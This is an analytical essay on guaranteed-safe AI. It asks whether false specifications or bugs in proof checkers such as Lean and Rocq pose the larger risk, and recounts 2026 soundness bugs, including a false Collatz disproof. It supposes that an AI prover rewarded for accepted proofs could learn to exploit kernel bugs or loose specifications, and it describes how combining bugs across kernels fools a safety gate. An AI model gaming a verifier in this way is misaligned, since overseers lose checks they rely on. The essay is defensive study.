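# Specification errors and checker errors: which is the binding risk for guaranteed-safe AI?

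## What does a safety proof depend on, and where can it fail?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals under which an AI system may act only when a computer program has checked a mathematical proof that the action, or the system's design, meets a formal standard of safety. The name and definition come from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) included "guaranteed safety by design" among its areas of research.

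Testing cannot show that a system is safe, because each test covers one situation and a safety claim covers every situation the system could meet. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, argue that one working attack shows that a program is unsafe, but no finite list of failed attacks shows that it is safe. Only a proof can do that. They also argue that even a proof moves risk to other places rather than removing it completely. The two places that matter most here are the program that checks the proof and the mathematical statement that the proof establishes.

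### One action, from proposal to verdict

The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, in the model's terms. A verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification within the model. The world model is needed because safety depends mostly on consequences, and without one, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. Their definition also requires the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution if feasible.

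A guarantee can be weaker than a full proof. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, from no quantitative assurance through various kinds of testing to formal proof, and they want level 8 or higher for strong guarantees. Some tools give a probability instead, such as *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components. Its procedures compute a lower bound on the chance that a requirement holds, and the bound is correct at least a stated fraction of the time. Formal proof is level 9 (level 10 adds only that humans can read the proof), so it is the fairest place to look for weaknesses in the approach.

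Dalrymple and colleagues sketch an application to self-driving cars, in which the specification is an ordered "rulebook" and the world model includes other road users, the weather and the time of day. In a toy version, a car travels at 20 metres per second, 50 metres behind another car going the same speed, and its AI system proposes to hold that speed for one more second. The world model assumes that the car ahead can decelerate by at most 8 m/s² and that the AI's own car can decelerate by at least 5 m/s². The specification is that the two cars never touch.

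A prover, meaning the program that searches for a proof, now has to show that the proposal is safe even if the car ahead brakes at once and as hard as it can. In that case the car ahead stops after $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres. The AI's car covers 20 metres during the second and another $20^2/(2 \times 5) = 40$ metres while braking, 60 in all. So the gap shrinks by at most 35 metres, and it started at 50. The prover writes this argument out in formal steps, the checker goes through them and accepts, and the car holds its speed. With a starting gap of 30 metres the same sum ends in a collision. No valid proof exists, a correct checker rejects whatever the prover submits, and the car brakes instead. (It still has room to do so, because the previous second's proof already allowed for braking at the end of that second.)

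Dalrymple and colleagues describe the verifier as a "gate" through which every output must pass. The gate may stay closed for a safe action because the prover failed to find a proof that exists. Kang and Kim prove that, for problems no algorithm can fully decide, a search with a limited budget will end without an answer in infinitely many cases that have one, however good the program that proposes candidates. These failures make the system less useful but no less safe. The argument over guaranteed-safe AI is about the opposite mistake, where the gate opens for a harmful action.

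### Why the checker needs trust and the prover does not

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which is either an axiom or the result of applying one of a few fixed rules to earlier steps. Finding a proof can take years of work or a great deal of computing, but checking it only requires confirming that each step follows the rules. A correct checker reaches the same verdict on a given proof whatever its source, so the prover can be a vast neural network that nobody understands, or even a dishonest one. Kang and Kim note that the number of steps a check takes can be bounded in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and say that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one.

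All of this trust then depends on the checker. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) states that a checker's verdict is only as strong as the checker's soundness. *Sciduction* (2012) defines a verifier as sound if it outputs "yes" only when $S \parallel E \models \Phi$, that is, only when the system $S$, running in the environment $E$, satisfies the property $\Phi$. Here $E$ is a mathematical model of the environment, not the environment itself.

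Most mathematicians and engineers who write formal proofs use a proof assistant, software such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq) that checks the proofs they write. These programs are large, so programmers keep errors out of the logic by confining it to a small core, the kernel. In the design that the British computer scientist Robin Milner introduced in the 1970s, only the kernel can create a theorem. Elaborate search procedures may run outside it, but they must convert their results into basic steps for the kernel to carry out, as the University of Cambridge's *Publications on LCF and HOL* explains. Lawrence Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, contrasts this with a second safeguard, storing the whole proof so that a separate program can check it again. Whoever writes that program has to trust only the program and the logic, not the proof. A presentation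 from Lean (2026) lists three independent kernels that can do this for Lean proofs, besides the standard one, and disagreement between kernels can expose a bug that would go unnoticed with only one.

Relying on a small proof checker can greatly reduce how much has to be trusted. In *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), Mark Adams examined the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, a 400-year-old claim about the densest way to stack equal spheres. Its main text was about 450,000 lines of script, which expand into some 1.3 billion basic steps. The logical core of HOL Light, the proof assistant that checked those steps, was about 900 lines by Adams's count. Other proof assistants have larger cores, such as Coq's, which had roughly 13,000 lines.

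The trusted base, meaning everything a user must trust, includes more than the kernel. It also includes the parser that turns typed text into formulas, the display routine that turns formulas back into text, and the underlying compiler, operating system and processor. A fault in the display routine, for example, can mislead a reader about which theorem the kernel has proved, even if the kernel's logic is correct.

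### Two errors, and a sorting program

Suppose an engineer wants a program $f$ that sorts lists of numbers, and writes down the requirement that the output is always in order:

$$\forall x.\ \mathrm{ordered}(f(x))$$

If a sorting program is required only to return a list that is in order, a program that returns the empty list for every input meets the requirement. An empty list has no two elements out of order, so the proof is short and valid, but the program is useless. This is a specification error, meaning that the formal statement is provable but does not secure what its author wanted. A better checker would not help, because the proof is already valid and it is the statement that needs to change. Paulson (2025), in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing*, gives the usual properties for sorting. The output should be in order and should be a permutation of the input, and one may also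 want records with equal keys to keep their original order. The permutation clause rules out the empty-list program, since the empty list is not a rearrangement of [2, 1]. Paulson adds that real uses also have time and memory requirements, which these properties leave out.

Now suppose the engineer has written the full requirement, but a bug in the checker lets it accept a proof that 0 = 1. This is a checker error. Ordinary arithmetic also proves that 0 ≠ 1, and in standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction. So the prover can derive that the empty-list program meets the full sorting requirement, or that any car at any distance may hold its speed. This kind of checker error is in one way much worse than a specification error, because it casts doubt on every theorem the checker accepts, whereas the bad sorting requirement affects only the programs built to it.

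People in the field do not always agree on which errors are specification errors and which are checker errors. Mario (2018), in *proof assistants and foundations of mathematics*, quotes a message in which Paulson recalled that a sufficiently devious Isabelle user could slip in a disguised circular definition and use it to prove 1 = 0. Paulson did not count this as a soundness bug, because he thought users should take responsibility for their definitions, but he agreed that it deserved a fix. For a safety gate, it seems better to count it as a checker error. A restricted mechanism for definitions is meant to stop them from introducing contradictions, and a prover that could exploit the loophole could get anything through the gate.

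### Adding up the risk

An accepted action can turn out harmful in three ways. The proof may be invalid. The proof may be valid while the world model, or some other assumption, is false. Or the proof may be valid and the assumptions true, while the specification permits the harm. No further possibility remains: if the proof is valid and everything it assumes is true, the action really does meet the specification, so any harm must be harm that the specification allows. Hence

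$$P(\text{accepted and harmful}) \le P_{\text{invalid proof}} + P_{\text{false model}} + P_{\text{permissive specification}}$$

where each term on the right is the chance that the gate accepts an action under that condition. The sum is an upper limit because some errors do no damage. A buggy checker may accept a broken proof of something that happens to be safe.

All three failures can happen to the car in the toy example. A faulty checker may accept an invalid proof that a gap of 30 metres is enough. If worn brakes deliver only 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 5, the car needs almost 87 metres to stop, so a gap of 50 is too short in the worst case, even though every step of the proof is correct. And if a cyclist is merging from the right, the world model may accurately predict the crash, but the proof is still valid because the specification covers only the car ahead.

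The false world model and the permissive specification are both faults of the formal statement being proved, which consists of the specification, model, definitions and assumptions. The term "specification error" covers both, and the discussion below names the specific fault where the difference matters. The distinction is old in hardware verification. *Theorem Proving and Algebra* (2021) reports that Avra Cohn, who worked on proofs about the VIPER microprocessor, emphasized that verification relates two mathematical models, one of the chip and one of the designers' intentions. Either model can be wrong, and the proof compares them only with each other. In *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, Naskrecki calls the match between a statement and what the mathematician meant the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee.

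Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI quantify the risk that the model is false. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a simple case in which the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each of $n$ steps. A specification proved within the model then holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error chance of one in a million per step and ten steps per second, this bound falls to about 96.5 percent after an hour of driving. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) similarly first proves a guarantee without probabilities, then argues that the car meets its safety goal as long as the proof's assumptions fail no more often than the goal allows. Both calculations assume that the checker is sound and that the specification forbids the right things.

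The sum also helps define the binding risk. A source of failure is binding if it would still limit safety after the other had become much rarer. If, for illustration, the probability is one in a million for an invalid proof and one in a thousand each for a false model and a permissive specification, a perfect checker would lower the total only from 0.002001 to 0.002. Making both faults in the formal statement a thousand times rarer would lower it to 0.000003, so specification errors are binding in this example. Checker errors would be binding if an invalid proof had a probability of one in a thousand and the other two faults one in a million each. The real values are unknown and may change, because a prover trained to get its proofs accepted may learn to find one kind of error or the other.

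### Paulson and Adams, January 2012

The disagreement predates the proposal. On 30 January 2012 Matthias Schmalz, who was writing a thesis at ETH Zurich, asked the Isabelle mailing list whether any theorem prover gave stronger guarantees of soundness than Isabelle, and whether there was evidence that the difference mattered in practice. Paulson, who created Isabelle, replied, "I have never seen a piece of work spoilt by soundness bugs". He had, however, often seen work spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms or proofs of irrelevant properties. He considered soundness vital, but not an excuse for users not to know what they were doing.

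Adams answered Schmalz too, listing ways to fool a proof assistant and claiming that about five lines of code could prove a falsehood in HOL Light without leaving a trace. (Adams had written a rival system, HOL Zero, and paid $100 to anyone who found a new flaw of this kind in it.) Adams conceded to Paulson that users had more important worries, but pointed out that formal proof was then largely confined to universities and a few specialist companies. If it became big business, Adams argued, firms would outsource proofs to contractors, and commercial pressure would tempt some of them to exploit soundness bugs on purpose. Adams compared the complacency to that of people in the 1970s and 1980s who had dismissed the danger of attacks on computers.

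In the same Schmalz thread, Randy Pollack, another researcher in the field, argued that the proofs were in principle no cause for worry because an independent program can recheck them. He said users must still read and understand the theorems they want to believe, along with every definition those theorems rely on. Adams replied that two systems with the same flaw in how they display formulas would both miss the problem.

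Adams and Paulson, the main parties to this debate, have not changed their positions much. In 2016 Adams advised anyone auditing a large formal proof to assume malicious intent rather than argue that an innocent error would be unlikely. In 2022 Paulson returned to the example of a dishonest contractor, imagining one who delivers a "verified" operating system and hides the shortcuts taken. Paulson wrote that building a proof assistant to withstand such a person "smacks of paranoia", and that the most important concern was still whether the definitions and theorem statements were right. But Paulson also complained in the same essay of having often seen computer security researchers formalize a protocol in a dubious way that favoured the result they wanted. This fits Adams's view of human nature rather well, and suggests that incentives can distort the statement as well as the proof.

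Paulson was reporting experience from a community in which most people who wrote proofs wanted them to be correct. Adams was making a forecast and had no example of a spoilt project. An AI system rewarded whenever a checker accepts its output is arguably closer to Adams's contractor than to Paulson's colleagues. Lean's developers now plan for that kind of adversary. In July 2026 they fixed two kernel bugs that a "malicious" program could have used to prove anything, according to Lean's (2026) release notes of 22 and 28 July. Neither set of notes mentions any work spoilt by these bugs.

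## How often have proof checkers accepted false theorems, and how fast were they repaired?

As of 2012, Paulson had never seen soundness bugs spoil a piece of work, but that leaves open how many such bugs there are and how long they last. People can trust a proof checker because they think soundness bugs are rare, or because they think the bugs are patchable, meaning that developers can repair each one soon after somebody finds it. Either claim can be true without the other. A checker could have only three bugs in thirty years that each last a decade, or a new bug every week that developers fix the same afternoon. The checker with weekly bugs might work quite well for pure mathematics, since anyone can run old proofs through the repaired program again. It would be much less suitable as a safety gate, because nobody can take back an action that the gate has already let through.

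### Isabelle and Rocq before the AI searches

Paulson counts about one soundness error a decade in Isabelle, in 2005, 2015 and 2025. Rocq's record looks far worse at first. Its developers' public list, Coq's *critical-bugs.md*, covers versions 8.0 to 8.20, or roughly 2004 to 2024. It contains 49 fixed bugs and six unfixed ones, or between two and three a year.

Some of that gap comes from how bugs are counted. The Rocq developers count library axioms that contradict each other, faults in the command that reports a proof's assumptions, and even one bug that never reached a release. By that standard, the disguised circular definition that Paulson declined to call a soundness bug would probably have counted too. But Rocq's kernel also performs many tasks, and the bugs cluster in the most demanding ones.

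The largest group, 19 of the 49 fixed bugs, concerns conversion, the step in which the kernel computes whether two expressions have the same value. A proof that $2+2=4$ consists almost entirely of this step. Rocq has three engines for conversion, a plain one and two faster ones that first compile the expressions. Most of the bugs were in the faster two. One bug mixed up the alternatives within a data type if there were more than 256 of them. Another translated two different names into the same name, which made it possible to equate True with False. On 32-bit computers, versions 8.10.0 to 8.10.2 multiplied long numbers wrongly, and the developers rated that bug critical because it affected every calculation with Rocq's big-number library.

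Most of the bugs would never affect an honest user. Where the developers give a risk rating, it is often some variant of "unlikely to be activated by chance", and none of the 55 entries mentions a project that had to withdraw a result. But some of the bugs were very old when they were found. In May 2006 a change to the kernel exempted certain definitions from part of the bookkeeping that stops a type of all types from containing itself. Without that bookkeeping, a relative of Russell's paradox yields a contradiction. The developers fixed the bug in August 2019, thirteen years later, and in November they had to fix a variant they had missed. They rated the risk of somebody triggering it by accident as moderate.

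Rocq also comes with a separate checker, coqchk, which rechecks compiled files without using the fast engines. Enrico Tassi, a Rocq developer, found one of the bugs by running coqchk over a large mathematics library. But coqchk shares its design and some of its authors with the main checker, so it also shares some of its mistakes. At least nine of the fixed bugs affected both, including the one from 2006.

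### An AI search in March 2026

All of these figures count bugs people happened to find, so they depend on how hard people looked. In March 2026 Tristan Stérin had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, search for bugs deliberately. With about 72 hours of compute, it produced seven proofs of False in Rocq. It also found two such proofs in nanoda, an alternative Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, and one in lean4lean, another alternative kernel that Mario Carneiro is writing in Lean itself. It found none in Lean's official kernel.

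Stérin's model found seven soundness errors in Rocq and none in Lean, but it had better expert hints for Rocq, so the gap may overstate how much sounder Lean is. The comparison with past discovery rates is more important. In three days of compute, the model found more than twice as many soundness errors in Rocq as Paulson counts for Isabelle in two decades. Even allowing for the differences between the two systems, the old rate must have been low largely because people searched so little.

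One weak spot was Rocq's guard checker, which makes sure that recursive functions terminate. A function defined by $f(n) = f(n)+1$ never terminates, and if the kernel accepted it, some number would equal its own successor, which is a contradiction. Rocq's changelog lists three inconsistencies of this general kind that the developers fixed in version 9.1, in September 2025, before Stérin's search. VulnCheck, a company that catalogues software vulnerabilities, credits Stérin with finding more. *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* describes a fault that dated from version 8.20, and *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* describes one that also affected every earlier version. Version 9.2, released in the same month as the experiment, repaired the guard checker's handling of nested recursive functions, which closed three bug reports.

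Other Rocq repairs took longer. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close* describes a fault in which a safety check disabled inside a module stayed off after the module ended. The kernel would then accept a contradiction, and the command that lists a proof's assumptions reported nothing unusual. The advisory ends with "No fix is available." According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* (2026), the Linux distribution Fedora opened a ticket for the fault on 24 August and closed it on 6 October, with Rocq 9.3.0, so its users waited about six weeks.

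VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes another guard-checker fault, for which a fix had been proposed but not merged when the advisory came out. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking* reports that one of the six unfixed bugs on the 8.20 list was still present in version 9.2.0. That bug lets a proof of False pass the assumption report, although coqchk rejects the file. Rocq's developers have evidently decided that some bugs can wait, which may be reasonable when the users are mathematicians checking their own work.

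### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Stérin's search found no bugs in Lean's official kernel, but the kernel had an arithmetic bug in 2022, and users still have to trust arithmetic. Since September 2026, building Lean with GMP, a widely used library for calculating with large numbers, has required version 6.3.0 or later, because bugs in older versions can make Lean produce unsound results in rare cases.

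In July 2026, four months after Stérin's experiment, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in the official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Stérin's clean result therefore showed only how far one model could get with one set of hints, and the bug was either already there or introduced soon after. Hulin's bug was fairly harmless in practice. To exploit it, a hostile program had to run in the same process as the kernel, and according to Lean's release note, such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

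A Lean file can contain a hostile program, because Lean can run code in a file while processing it. Mathematicians use this feature, called metaprogramming, to add notation and automate routine steps. Such code can also change what the source text means, write to the disk, or give the kernel a definition that ordinary source code could never produce. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?*, a 2026 LessWrong post by two formal-methods specialists who sign as Max and Thomas, calls Lean "terrifying" from a security standpoint for this reason.

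The next bug was worse. The Collatz conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a specialist in verified software, published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to prove the conjecture false. The file had no gaps marked as unproved, and both Lean's official kernel and a copy of nanoda accepted it.

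In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator and chief architect, traces the bug to how the kernel handled nested data types. Lean users can define their own data types, and a definition can be nested, as when each node of a tree holds a list of smaller trees. To handle the inner list, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. This auxiliary type omitted phantom parameters, which are labels attached to a data type but not used in its contents. The kernel checked the auxiliary type but did not check the expressions that had been omitted, so a malformed expression could go undetected and be used to prove False.

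Lean's frontend, which translates source text for the kernel, does check that place and would have rejected the definition, but Kumar's file used metaprogramming to send it directly to the kernel. De Moura classes the fault as an implementation bug, meaning that Lean's logic is fine and the program failed to apply it, though the distinction makes no difference to someone relying on the verdict.

Nanoda had a different bug. It checked the place that the official kernel skipped, but until about a week before the Lean report it failed to verify one detail of a projection, an expression that takes a single field out of a record. Kumar's proof put such an expression in that place, so both the official kernel and the older nanoda accepted it. Jeremy Chen had independently reported the nanoda bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but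 cannot rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that models strong enough to find such bugs had simply become available.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan cut the file down to a small proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after the report and released a patched version the same day. By then the false proof had been public for three days, and the bug is older than the proof.

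The episode harmed nobody. Kumar meant it as a cheeky launch for a company that uses a rival, formally verified checker, and the LessWrong post notes that anyone who reviewed the file, including Claude, could find the trick. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson recalled that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too: "for all I know, a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow". Still, the episode is close to what Adams predicted in 2012, because someone with a commercial motive deliberately built a proof around a kernel bug and made sure it got past the backup.

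### More bugs, August and September

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI soon found more programming mistakes in the kernel by searching it with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), published on 10 August, describes five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth possible one. A month later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) added three more ways to prove False, all of which Selsam had reported using OpenAI's internal models. That makes eight soundness bugs in 54 days, counting from the release that fixed Hulin's bug.

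The three faults in the September release were of different kinds. In the first, the kernel stored the results of earlier comparisons in a way that made later results depend on which checks had come before. In the second, a test for whether something counts as a proposition returned "no" when it should have stopped with an error, and the kernel then skipped a safeguard. The third could not be found by reading the kernel's logical rules, because it was in the runtime, the layer of software that manages memory for Lean programs. A counter there could overflow and corrupt the kernel's data if the computer had at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

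Around the same time, the security company Trail of Bits found a contradiction outside the kernel, described in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*. It involved a function that extracts part of a text string. For an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gives the empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole original string. Lean lets users prove some statements by running compiled code and trusting the result. Because the two results differed, the researchers could show that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and then "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

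This is a checker error only for someone who trusts the compiler. Lean records that trust as an extra axiom, which appeared in the Fermat proof's list of assumptions. A check that rejected any axiom outside a short approved list would have blocked the proof.

### Do several kernels protect each other?

In March 2026 de Moura claimed that some independent kernel had caught every soundness bug in Lean, though not necessarily the same kernel each time. That claim faced a hard test over the summer, and the results differ from bug to bug. Every fault in this table led the official kernel to accept an invalid proof.

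| Fault, 2026 | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom parameters (Collatz) | Older version fooled through a second bug; current version not | Had the same bug |
| Other kernel mistakes found by OpenAI, fixed in August | Caught all of them | Not reported |
| Answers that depended on earlier questions | Caught both known exploits | Not reported |
| Faulty test for propositions | Also accepted the false proof | Believed not to have the bug |
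| Counter overflow in the runtime | Unaffected | Probably exposed, as a Lean program |

Read strictly, de Moura's claim is consistent with what happened in July, because nanoda never had the phantom-parameter bug and a current copy would have rejected Kumar's proof. But the claim is only about bugs, and a safety gate has to stop bad proofs. Even if every bug is missing from at least one kernel, a proof can get past all the kernels by exploiting one bug in the first and another in the second, as Kumar's did. Lean's release note warns that proofs can be built to do this, and advises anyone who has to deal with malicious proofs to keep nanoda up to date as well.

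De Moura's claim was weakened further in September, when a single false proof exploiting the faulty test for propositions got past both the official kernel and nanoda, with no need to combine anything. His claim holds in that case only if lean4lean rejects the proof, and Lean's developers say only that they believe lean4lean does not have the bug. Lean4lean could not have replaced nanoda in general, because its treatment of data types was copied from the official kernel, along with the Collatz bug. A user would have needed current versions of all three kernels to have a good chance of rejecting everything on the list.

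Suppose that on a given day one kernel has an exploitable bug with probability $a$ and another independently has one with probability $b$, and that a proof can always combine the bugs. Then the pair is vulnerable with probability $ab$. If both probabilities are 0.1, adding the second kernel reduces the risk from 10 percent to 1 percent. If both are 0.9, it only reduces the risk from 90 percent to 81 percent. In hindsight, the probabilities for the summer of 2026 were probably close to 1, because the releases in use contained bugs that nobody had yet reported. The extra kernels still made an attack harder, since the attacker had to find two bugs and fit them into one proof. How much protection that gives depends on the attacker's ability, and in July one person with an AI model found two bugs and combined them in this way.

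According to de Moura, Lean's developers responded to the case by running nanoda by default in their public checking service, tracking its updates daily, and supporting people who want to write new kernels. Breitner has also built a tool, lean-inductive-models, that translates Lean's complicated data types into simpler ones and checks the translation. It caught both exploits of the bug in which answers depended on earlier questions. A checker that works differently is less likely to repeat the same mistake than another one built to the same design.

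### Checking proofs in isolation

Using several kernels doesn't help if a hostile file can tamper with the program that runs them or change the theorem unnoticed. Lean addresses this with Comparator, a program first developed for a competition in which AI systems submit Lean proofs. Lean's *Comparator* describes how the user writes a "challenge" file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and the other party supplies a "solution" file with the proof filled in. The program processes each file in a sandbox, which limits what the file's code can touch, and exports the resulting definitions and proofs as plain data. It then checks that every definition used in the theorem is the same in both files, that the proof uses only approved axioms, and that the kernel accepts the exported proof when it replays it. It can optionally run nanoda on the proof as well.

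Comparator blocks many tricks. Hulin's bug did not affect it, because the hostile program never enters the process that runs the check. It would also have rejected the Trail of Bits proof under the example three-axiom list in its documentation. But Kumar's malformed definition survived the export, since it was ordinary data by then, and the kernel at the other end repeated the error. Of the five definite soundness bugs in the August release notes, two could fool a Comparator user who had not turned on nanoda. Turning it on would apparently not have helped with the September fault, because nanoda shared that fault and is the only extra kernel that Comparator currently supports.

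The documentation lists other conditions that must hold. The sandbox, the operating system and the hardware must all work, and the recommended command includes a workaround for a known weakness in the sandbox. The user must not have compiled the solution file beforehand, because compiling it could have altered the challenge. Everything the challenge file imports must also be trustworthy.

Comparator, a tool for catching checker errors, also cannot determine whether a challenge states the intended problem. Some challenges leave a definition blank for the solver, such as "fill in true or false, and prove that your answer is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis". A solver can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof of equivalence correct but trivial. According to Lean's documentation, an additional verifier, possibly a human, must therefore always look at such solutions.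 This is a specification error, and no improvement to the kernel would remove it.

One proposed repair after the Collatz case was to restrict metaprogramming so that nobody could express the attack. De Moura rejects this because an attacker can bypass metaprogramming by writing Lean's compiled files directly or modifying memory. The kernel itself must therefore reject malformed input, whatever its source. This seems clearly right for guaranteed-safe AI, where the prover is untrusted.

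### Checkers that are themselves proved correct

A proof checker is a program, so in principle it can be proved correct too. Kumar helped to write Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light whose developers proved that it accepts only valid proofs. Their proof extends to the machine code, so it covers the compiler as well as the kernel's logic. Such a proof is meant to exclude faults like the one in the compiled string function, where the code and its logical definition disagree.

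Lean has nothing equivalent yet. Lean4lean is meant to become a verified kernel, and Carneiro and others are proving that it follows Lean's logic. Their consistency proof does not yet cover user-defined data types, so the code that handles them is as risky as any other unverified code. The Collatz bug was in this part of Lean's kernel, and lean4lean had it too. De Moura says that completing this part of the proof would have exposed the bug. That is probably true, because the proof could not be completed while a necessary check was missing.

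Verifying a checker does not remove the need for trust either. Somebody has to write the formal statement "this checker is sound" correctly, and another checker has to check it. Writing the statement requires an exact description of the logic. In the LessWrong post, Thomas complains that Lean's logic is currently defined partly by "whatever the kernel accepts", which gives a verifier nothing to compare the kernel with. Still, trusting the specification of a logic is much safer than trusting the specification of a car's surroundings, because the rules of a logic are fixed and fairly short, and many people can study them for years.

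### Rare, or patchable?

The 2026 record is much stronger evidence against the claim that checker errors are rare than against the claim that they can be patched. Eight ways to prove False were found in Lean in under eight weeks, and seven were found in Rocq in one experiment. These findings contradict the idea that a mature kernel has about one bug per decade. They come from small kernels that experts have studied for years. The solvers and neural-network verifiers that engineers use for physical systems are a separate and probably harder case.

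These findings are compatible with Paulson's experience. According to Lean's developers, all three September bugs needed a deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician writing ordinary source code would never have met them. Honest users rarely trigger such bugs, but the same rate can't be assumed for a prover that searches for any input the kernel will accept. Guaranteed-safe AI assumes that the prover may be dishonest, so the relevant rate is the one that Stérin and Selsam measured, which depends on the strength of the searcher. Nobody knows yet whether the bugs in Lean's kernel are running out. The September bugs came after a round of fixes and extra internal checks, which suggests that they had not run out by then, though eight bugs are too few to show a trend.

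The claim that checker bugs are patchable holds up better, at least for Lean, where developers fixed the Collatz bug within an hour of the report and the Trail of Bits memory fault within about three hours. The repairs to Lean's 2026 kernel bugs were all local, and none required a change to its logic. Rocq's developers took six weeks to fix one fault and have left others open for years, apparently because of staffing and priorities. No one has described any of these bugs as impossible to fix. However, a patch protects only against later actions and can't undo a harmful one that a gate has already let through. The quick repairs also depended on somebody reporting the bug, which a prover that benefits from the bug has no reason to do.

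Max and Thomas have bet $256 on how well people would cope without such a report. Max wins if, within a year, someone publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator and that experienced Lean programmers discuss for at least 48 hours before anyone finds the flaw. The flaw may be a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong statement. Thomas expects more soundness bugs and expects AI systems to exploit them, but is betting that the community would find the flaw sooner. A proof that exploits a kernel bug tends to look odd when examined in some other way. The malformed definition in the Collatz proof, for example, produces an error when someone writes it as ordinary source code. Thomas admits that this argument is weakest for wrong statements, where there may be nothing odd to find. It also assumes that people have time to look, as mathematicians do and as engineers would when checking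 a system's design before switching it on. A gate that approves one second of driving at a time leaves no time for review, so any protection against a bad proof must already be running when the proof arrives.

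## Does the record of small checkers carry over to verifiers of physical systems?

Lean's kernel only has to check the steps of a finished proof, and it still had eight soundness bugs in one summer. The programs engineers use to verify a braking controller, part of a power grid or an image classifier are usually much larger. Most of them also search for the answer themselves, so there may be no finished proof to check independently. If a safety gate relies on such a program, the trusted base includes the program's search strategy, its numerical libraries and sometimes the software that runs its graphics card. This is probably the best reason to doubt that checker errors are a minor problem.

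### Four kinds of verifier

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, such as Z3 or cvc5, takes a formula that mixes logic with arithmetic and searches for values that make it true. To verify the car from the toy example, an engineer would have the solver search for a combination of speeds, gap and braking that the world model allows and that ends in a collision. If the solver finds one, it returns "sat" and the values, which anyone can check by putting them into the formula. If none exists, it returns "unsat", and the car is safe within the model. A wrong "unsat" could lead to an unsafe car being approved, whereas a wrong "sat" only raises a false alarm. An "unsat" on its own also gives the engineer nothing to check.

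A reachability tool computes a set that contains every state a system can reach within a given time. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so the tool encloses it in simpler shapes. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, uses zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with flat sides. If the enclosure contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. The user has to trust that the enclosure is large enough at every step, after approximation and rounding.

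Neural-network verifiers mostly check robustness, such as whether a classifier gives the same label to every image that differs only slightly from a given one. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition in 2025 and 2026, passes upper and lower bounds through the network layer by layer. If the final bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, it splits the problem into cases and repeats the process on each. It runs on the machine-learning library PyTorch and Nvidia's CUDA software, and it needs the commercial optimizer Gurobi for some problems. The logical core of a proof assistant such as HOL Light is far smaller.

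Other tools only bound a probability. One mode of Vanderbilt University's NNV tool uses conformal prediction, which samples the network's behaviour and computes a range that should contain the next output with a chosen probability. This scales to larger networks, but the user must trust that future inputs resemble the sample, which is a poor assumption if an adversary picks them. SobolBox, which searches for extreme outputs by sampling, can answer "unsat" when it finds no violation, and its own developer calls these answers unsound. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that SobolBox got 10 right and 33 wrong on a set of logic puzzles with known answers.

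### Fuzzing the solvers

Researchers look for bugs in solvers by fuzzing, which means generating many inputs automatically and watching for crashes and wrong answers. In *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020) described Z3 and CVC4, the predecessor of cvc5, as very stable and reliable. By their count, Z3 had fewer than 150 reported soundness bugs in just over three years, and CVC4 had fewer than 50 in just over eight. Those are good records for solvers, but Paulson counts about one soundness error a decade in Isabelle. Winterer and colleagues then found many more bugs in Z3 and CVC4 with a very simple method, replacing an operator in an existing formula with another that accepts the same types of input.

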